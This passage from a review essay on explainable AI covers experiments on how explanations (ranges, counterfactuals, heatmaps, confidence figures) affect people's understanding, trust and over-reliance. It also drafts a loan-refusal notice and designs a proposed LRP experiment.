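Everyone completed the same three blocks. In the first, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and their group's type of explanation, and estimated the true price. In the second, they saw 20 more houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. In the third, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Better accuracy in this block improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

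The table shows how much each type of explanation reduced errors in the first block compared with no explanation. The reductions are in standard deviations of the errors, after a statistical transformation.

| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Range | 0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only ranges were significantly better than no explanation. In the third block, too, only people who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people without explanations. This difference disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden. In the second block, no group was significantly better than another at estimating prices or predicting the model's output.

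The results of Röber and colleagues do not support their claim to have clearly shown that ranges are superior to the other explanations. They report no statistically significant differences between the explanation types. Ranges reduced errors by only 0.041 more than single counterfactuals did, a third of the gap between single counterfactuals and no explanation. One result can pass the usual threshold for significance and another narrowly miss it even when there is no real difference between them.

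It is also unclear whether ranges improved understanding. Participants saw the model's prediction in the first block, and it tended to be more accurate than their own estimates. Someone who stayed closer to the prediction would have made smaller errors without understanding the model any better. That would also explain why people who had seen ranges relied on the model more but were no better at predicting its output.

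The task was quite different from a credit decision, because nobody needed the house price to be 50,000 euros lower. Unexpectedly, men made larger errors than women and relied less on the model, and age, education and experience with AI did not explain the difference. The experiment gives a lender some reason to try ranges, but it does not justify replacing an explanation that already works.

### What doctors, patients and employees prefer

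People's preferences can affect whether they read an explanation, but do not show whether they understand it. Preferences also differ between groups. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of clinical scenarios in which both physicians and stand-ins for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Research has not yet established which types of explanation clinicians value most, according to the introduction to *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*.

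In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians to compare several types of explanation for medical images. The physicians rated a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report as the easiest to understand, the most complete, the quickest to use and the most applicable. A box alone, like a relevance map, shows only a location, and the report can add what is there. But when Wagner and Schlippe included false diagnoses, half of the physicians trusted them, despite their medical training and the explanations they could check.

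Employees of a car manufacturer also preferred text. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) developed explanations for a model at BMW that suggests how much the company should contribute to a customer's repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. They showed four designs to 23 people, including assessors, managers and IT specialists. About half chose the same one, compared with the quarter expected by chance. It was a text that ranked the most important features and included some of the decision logic, though it did not show how important each feature was in absolute terms, as the charts could.

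This result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to favour rules because the company already used a rule-based system. They had also expected counterfactuals to be less useful to assessors than to dealers and customers, who could use them to get a larger contribution. The survey included no customers, so it cannot confirm this.

Most participants agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would help them work faster, but Haas and colleagues measured neither trust nor speed and had no comparison group without explanations. The participants had also been involved in the design, which the researchers think improved their attitude towards the system. The survey is good evidence that a company should show drafts to its users before choosing a format, but weaker evidence that text is always best.

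### Writing a notice for the refused applicant

These studies support some choices about presentation much better than others.

| Choice | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Use words rather than a chart | Haas and colleagues, Wagner and Schlippe | Preference, not comprehension |
| Mention few features | An experiment with 1,250 laypeople | Better predictions of a simple model |
| Use categories where possible | Warren and colleagues | Better predictions |
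| Give ranges | Röber and colleagues | Better than no explanation, but not clearly better than single values |
| Let people try other values | None of these studies | Untested |
| State the limits | Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Wagner and Schlippe | There is a problem, but the remedy is untested |

Alqaraawi and colleagues review earlier research in which laypeople were better at estimating a model's output when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. They point out that this model needed only simple multiplication, so the result may not apply to a neural network. However, Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features rather than fewer. For the loan network, naming the two main reasons and offering a separate change for each is a reasonable compromise.

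In the SafeLimit study, people understood explanations about categories, such as gender or a full stomach, more readily than explanations about numbers, such as weight or units of alcohol. Warren and colleagues suggest that "from bad to good" may be easier to understand than a credit score rising from 3.4 to 4.6. The loan network allows a similar simplification, because it approves everyone whose debt is at most half of their income. This rule is easy to remember, and it still holds if the applicant changes jobs. However, the applicant would have to pay off 5,000 euros to meet it, when about 1,430 euros would be enough. The lender could mention the rule, but should not present it as the minimum needed for approval.

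The explanation can accurately give the required income as a range, because any income of 32,500 euros or more leads to approval if nothing else changes. Including "or more" also prevents the applicant from thinking they must earn exactly 32,500 euros.

An online form that runs the network on other values would let applicants explore changes that suit them. Research that Warren and colleagues review indirectly supports this idea. It found that people are worse at working out a counterfactual themselves than at predicting an outcome, and the form would work out the counterfactual for them. It is not known whether applicants would understand the network better after using the form.

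Explanations can persuade people even when the system is wrong, which is the reason to state limits. In a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions, summarised by Columbia DBMI, fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. Counterfactuals can also be persuasive. In experiments that Byrne describes, a fifth to a quarter of participants gave up a strong preference when an AI system recommended the opposite. With a counterfactual explanation, between a third and nearly half did so, while a matching causal explanation had no such effect.

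Putting these choices together, the notice could read:

> An automated system refused your application, mainly because of your debt and your income. It would have approved the application if your debt had been 18,500 euros or less, or if your income had been 32,500 euros or more, with everything else unchanged. This explanation describes how the system works today, and we may change the system before you apply again. The explanation does not mean that having less debt or a higher income would make you more likely to repay a loan.

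Before using such a notice, the lender can test it by asking people outside the company to predict decisions. Most should be able to say that a debt of 17,000 euros would have been low enough. Many would probably predict a refusal for a debt of 19,000 euros and an income of 31,000 euros, because neither figure reaches the value in the notice. But the two changes together raise the score to 0.1, so the network would approve the loan. If applicants often combine small changes like these, the notice should include an example of such a combination.

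## Testing whether explanations build trust, and whether the trust is warranted

Increasing trust was one of the most common goals of explanation in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. More trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it, and people can understand an explanation and still trust the system too much. A useful experiment therefore also has to record what people do when the system is wrong.

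### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking how reliable the system seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is behaviour, measured most simply by how often people follow the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, so experimenters can judge whether it is appropriate only in cases with a known right answer.

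An explanation can raise trust and reliance and still make reliance less appropriate. Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 70 of them and wrong about 30. These invented figures show what could happen:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust rating, 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| All advice followed | 68 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
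| Right advice followed | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 69 |

With the explanations, the officer follows 7 more pieces of right advice, but also 12 more that are wrong. A manager who saw only the first two rows would think the explanations had worked.

The number of correct decisions also depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right about 90 applications and the officer followed the same shares of right and wrong advice, the explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to 83. With these shares, explanations increase the number of correct decisions whenever the model is right more than 80% of the time. But the officer would still accept 80% of the wrong advice instead of 40%, and that would do more harm if the model's accuracy later dropped.

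For this reason, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) measures the two kinds of mistake separately:

over-reliance = wrong final decisions after wrong advice / all wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong final decisions after right advice / all right advice

In the example, over-reliance doubles from 40% to 80%, while under-reliance falls from 20% to 10%.

These formulas also count mistakes that people would have made without any advice. Other studies avoid this by recording a first answer before the advice appears. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with teams that used AI to help answer questions. Wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help (under-reliance). But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Teams that were better at answering questions were not better at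 using AI. The low overall rates do not show that these teams were more careful than people in other studies, because the two ways of counting divide by different totals.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for either measure. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, compared people's trust ratings with how often they agreed with the AI. The correlation was −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in the third. However, the paper also describes people with higher trust as more likely to follow the AI, which contradicts the negative correlations. Whichever sign is correct, a correlation of 0.35 means trust accounts for only about 12% of the variation in agreement.

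### What a sound experiment needs

Above all, an experiment needs a group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students difficult visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Of the four groups with AI, one saw only the AI's answer and the other three also saw additional information. These four groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Without the answer-only group, the researchers could have credited the explanations with a gain of about 30 percentage points that came almost entirely from the answers.

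Many studies have no adequate comparison. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) excluded 82 papers because they had no control group. The control group could be either people working without AI or people using AI without explanations, so some of the remaining studies still could not isolate the effect of an explanation.

Researchers should also assign people to groups at random and report how they did it, which many of the studies in Haag's analysis failed to do. The AI has to make some mistakes, because if its advice is always right, someone who follows it blindly gets a perfect score. Cohen and colleagues therefore picked puzzles so that every group with AI saw six correct and four incorrect answers.

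The final requirement is enough people. At the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly

16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.09, which is Haag's estimate of the average benefit of explanations, takes almost 2,000 people per group. Cohen and colleagues had 20 per group, enough to detect only differences of about 0.9. They did not calculate a sample size in advance, and they advise caution about results that show no effect.

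### Whether explanations raise trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.204 in one statistical model and 0.196 in another that allows the true effect to vary between studies. The abstract calls this "moderate", but the paper's scale classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. A correlation of 0.2 means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

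The average also combines very different results. The I² statistic was 78%, so most of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation doesn't show the direction of influence, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably.

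Two newer experiments differ just as widely. In one, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with AI assistance. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

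| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

These effects are large, but they moved people only from distrust to roughly the middle of the scale. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the effect of explanations on trust to respect, because an explanation signals that the court takes people's need to understand seriously.

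The other experiment found almost no effect of explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation, apparently in the same fact-checking experiment as *Show me the evidence*. On a scale from 10 to 50, people rated their own reliance on the AI at 33.9 with explanations of the verdict, 33.4 with explanations of uncertainty and 32.0 with no explanation, which was not a significant difference. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ between the groups either, but it was higher when the AI was more certain and, to a smaller extent, when its advice was correct.

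The people in the court study imagined being the subject of a decision, whereas the fact-checkers made decisions themselves. That could explain the gap, because someone who has lost a case has reason to care about being treated with respect, while a fact-checker mainly needs the right answer. A refused loan applicant is in a similar position to someone who has lost a case.

Trust sometimes has little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. Residents appreciated the details of the calculation, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. A bank cannot gain that kind of trust by improving its explanations.

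### Mixed results among clinicians

Doctors also respond inconsistently to explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, reviews ten studies with practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two participants.

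In the largest study, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust and use an AI system if they considered its results explainable. This is again a correlation between two opinions. In another study, about 70% of pathology specialists said highlighted regions in tissue images had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. People may be wrong about what changed their minds, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between groups.

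In an X-ray study with 223 physicians, doctors in internal and emergency medicine made better diagnoses when the advice came with markings on the image, but they were no more confident in their diagnoses. Radiologists, who could read the images well without help, did not benefit significantly. The study's title limits the benefit to correct advice, so the study does not show that the markings would help doctors notice when the advice is wrong.

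Interviews with physicians and pharmacists in cancer care suggest why explanations often fail. Some participants skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, too complex, or too slow to read when making a decision. Others misunderstood them. Some looked only for confirmation of what they already thought, and an explanation used that way cannot correct a first impression.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

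Haag's meta-analysis measured how often people made the right decision, not how much they trusted the AI. It covers 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose between given options, and reports differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
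| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Attributions against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, AI with explanations would raise accuracy by about five points over no support, but by less than one point over AI alone. Even that small gain is doubtful, because it was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and without the high-risk studies the average is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The comparison with AI alone may understate the benefit of explanations, because Haag counted people who saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure as having AI alone.

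The difference between the three types of explanation was not significant (p = 0.49), so the table does not show that attributions work and counterfactuals don't. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a benefit twice as large as the average. The tasks also suit counterfactuals badly, because someone deciding whether a borrower will repay gains little from knowing what would have changed the model's answer. A refused applicant may want exactly that information. Haag also left out experiments in which people predict the model's output, so the analysis does not contradict the evidence that counterfactuals can help people learn how a simple system behaves.

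Averages like these can also hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, as in the loan officer's table. If an explanation makes people follow more of both, their accuracy could stay the same.

### How trust can rise without cause

An experiment on whether explanations build trust can include a group that receives empty explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. For example, a lender could write, "We refused your application because our system's analysis of your data did not support approval." That sentence would fit every refusal, right or wrong. If empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did, the increase could not come from anything people had learned about the decision.

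The court study had no such group, as far as its published results show, and the results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones. A lower intention to appeal is welcome if the ruling was right, but if it was wrong, the explanation made people less likely to have it corrected. A lender, like a court, has an incentive to prefer explanations that reduce complaints, and could choose them on that basis without checking whether the complaints were justified.

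Real explanations can also persuade people whether the AI is right or wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's after seeing an explanation. Among people without experience of AI, text explanations led to a switch in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. The explanations made the AI more convincing but hardly helped these people tell good advice from bad. Across all types of explanation, wrong advice misled 40.2% of inexperienced people and 32.3% of experienced ones, so experience gave only limited protection. Atf and Lewis describe a study of claims and misinformation in which explanations increased trust more for false claims than for true ones.

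Explanations can also change people's confidence without changing their accuracy. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

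The AI's answer improved accuracy but didn't change confidence, while the explanation raised confidence but didn't change accuracy. These results combine two kinds of explanation, half of them texts written by a language model and half heatmaps.

Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues for the finding that a person and an AI together often do no better than the stronger of the two alone. To do better, the person has to reject the AI's advice when it is wrong, and an explanation that is equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong does not help with that.

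Even a perfectly faithful explanation can increase unwarranted trust. If a clerk has recorded the refused applicant's debt as 2,000 euros too high, the relevance scores and the nearest counterfactual still describe the model's calculation accurately, and neither indicates that the refusal was a mistake. An explanation helps people catch such mistakes when it contains something they can check against their own knowledge, such as the recorded debt.

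### Explanations compared with confidence figures

A simpler way to help people judge an AI's advice is to show the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right. An early comparison, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that these estimates affected how much people trusted individual predictions, but explanations did not. People who saw explanations made no better decisions than those who saw only the predictions, and if anything their decisions tended to be worse.

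The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but less firmly than its percentages suggest, because the differences in error correction across the four groups with AI just missed statistical significance (p = .055). Students who saw a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%.

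There are two further reasons for caution. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, so the two groups had to catch different mistakes. Also, students who rejected a wrong answer got credit only if they found the right one among eight panels. Students without AI found the right panel for only 24.6% of all the puzzles, so a low correction rate partly reflects the puzzles' difficulty as well as any over-reliance.

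The result reversed when the researchers used ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 other students and advice from ChatGPT-5:

| What students saw | Right advice followed | Errors corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
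| With the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's own explanations helped participants whether the advice was right or wrong, and the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The advantage in overall accuracy is statistically significant. However, the paper reports the same test result for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

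One likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can check a verbal description of a visual pattern. The probabilities were also less useful in the law test, because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Even the best group of students corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

Confidence figures help only if they are accurate, and people often don't notice when they aren't. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26.2% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised this. Their rate of over-reliance was 41.3%, compared with 28.2% for people whose AI gave accurate confidence figures. Yet the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so asking people how much they trusted the AI would not have revealed the problem. Before a lender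 shows its loan officers a figure such as "90% certain", it should check past cases to see whether the model was right in about 90% of them.

### Making people decide first, and other remedies

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice, for instance by having them enter their own decision first. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) presents them as a way to reduce overreliance. A loan officer would record "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then see the model's recommendation. These records also help measure how often the advice changes a right decision into a wrong one.

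People who decide before seeing the AI's advice may then defend their first answer against good advice. In the three-stage puzzle experiment, each additional point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer by about 42%. This resistance protects people from wrong advice only if they are confident for good reasons. *Are You Really Sure?* therefore looks at whether confidence matches accuracy in people as well as in the AI.

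Errors remain hard to find even with forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs on people who used AI to write texts. Participants judged whether the AI's plan and draft contained errors, and were generally less accurate in the three tasks with planted errors than in the two without any.

Another approach is to change the explanation itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes experiments in which an AI proposed a route that sometimes went through a wall. People relied on the wrong route less when the explanation highlighted where it went through the wall than when the explanation simply stopped there. The more obvious an explanation made the mistake, the less people over-relied on the AI. This fits the example of the wrongly recorded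 debt, but a credit decision seldom contains a sign of error as clear as a route through a wall.

A system could also give explanations only when they are likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that people tend to believe plausible texts without checking their logic. It tests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which should reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. A bank using this method would have to estimate each employee's trust continuously, and the explanations could easily end up persuading employees whose doubts are correct.

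Finally, the software can be set to ask a person only in the less clear cases. Cohen and colleagues used one group's answers from the puzzle experiment to calculate how accurate this would have been. They counted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. The accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than that of any actual group, but they calculated this after the experiment, so it still needs a proper test. If a lender did this, no person would decide the clearest cases, which in the EU can trigger the rules on fully automated decisions.

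These remedies are for people who make decisions, but a refused loan applicant can only accept the refusal, act on the advice or challenge the result. The closest the applicant can come to deciding first is to check the recorded data before reading the explanation for the refusal.

### How little of this evidence concerns LRP

Almost none of these experiments tested LRP. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined, 20 used visualisation methods, a group that includes LRP and integrated gradients, but the paper gives no separate correlation for them. Haag's figure of 0.11 is for attributions in general. The search terms used to find studies for it included LIME and SHAP but not LRP, although the broader terms could also have found LRP studies.

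The heatmaps in the puzzle experiments came from a different method, which covers part of the image and measures how much the score changes. The 20 students who saw these heatmaps did no better than the group that saw only the AI's answer. They gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.54 from the group that saw probabilities, but the difference was not significant. LRP maps might do better or worse. The most direct evidence is still the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which used LRP maps, but its participants only predicted what the network would do and did not have to decide whether to follow it.

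An experiment on LRP would need at least three groups, all shown the same right and wrong outputs of a network. One group would see only the outputs, another would also see LRP maps, and the third would see the outputs with maps from a copy of the network that has random weights. The random maps would serve as the empty explanations, since they can look like real ones but contain no information about what the network has learned. If both kinds of map raised trust equally, the increase would not depend on what the network had computed. If only the real maps helped people reject wrong outputs, that would be evidence that LRP supports warranted trust.
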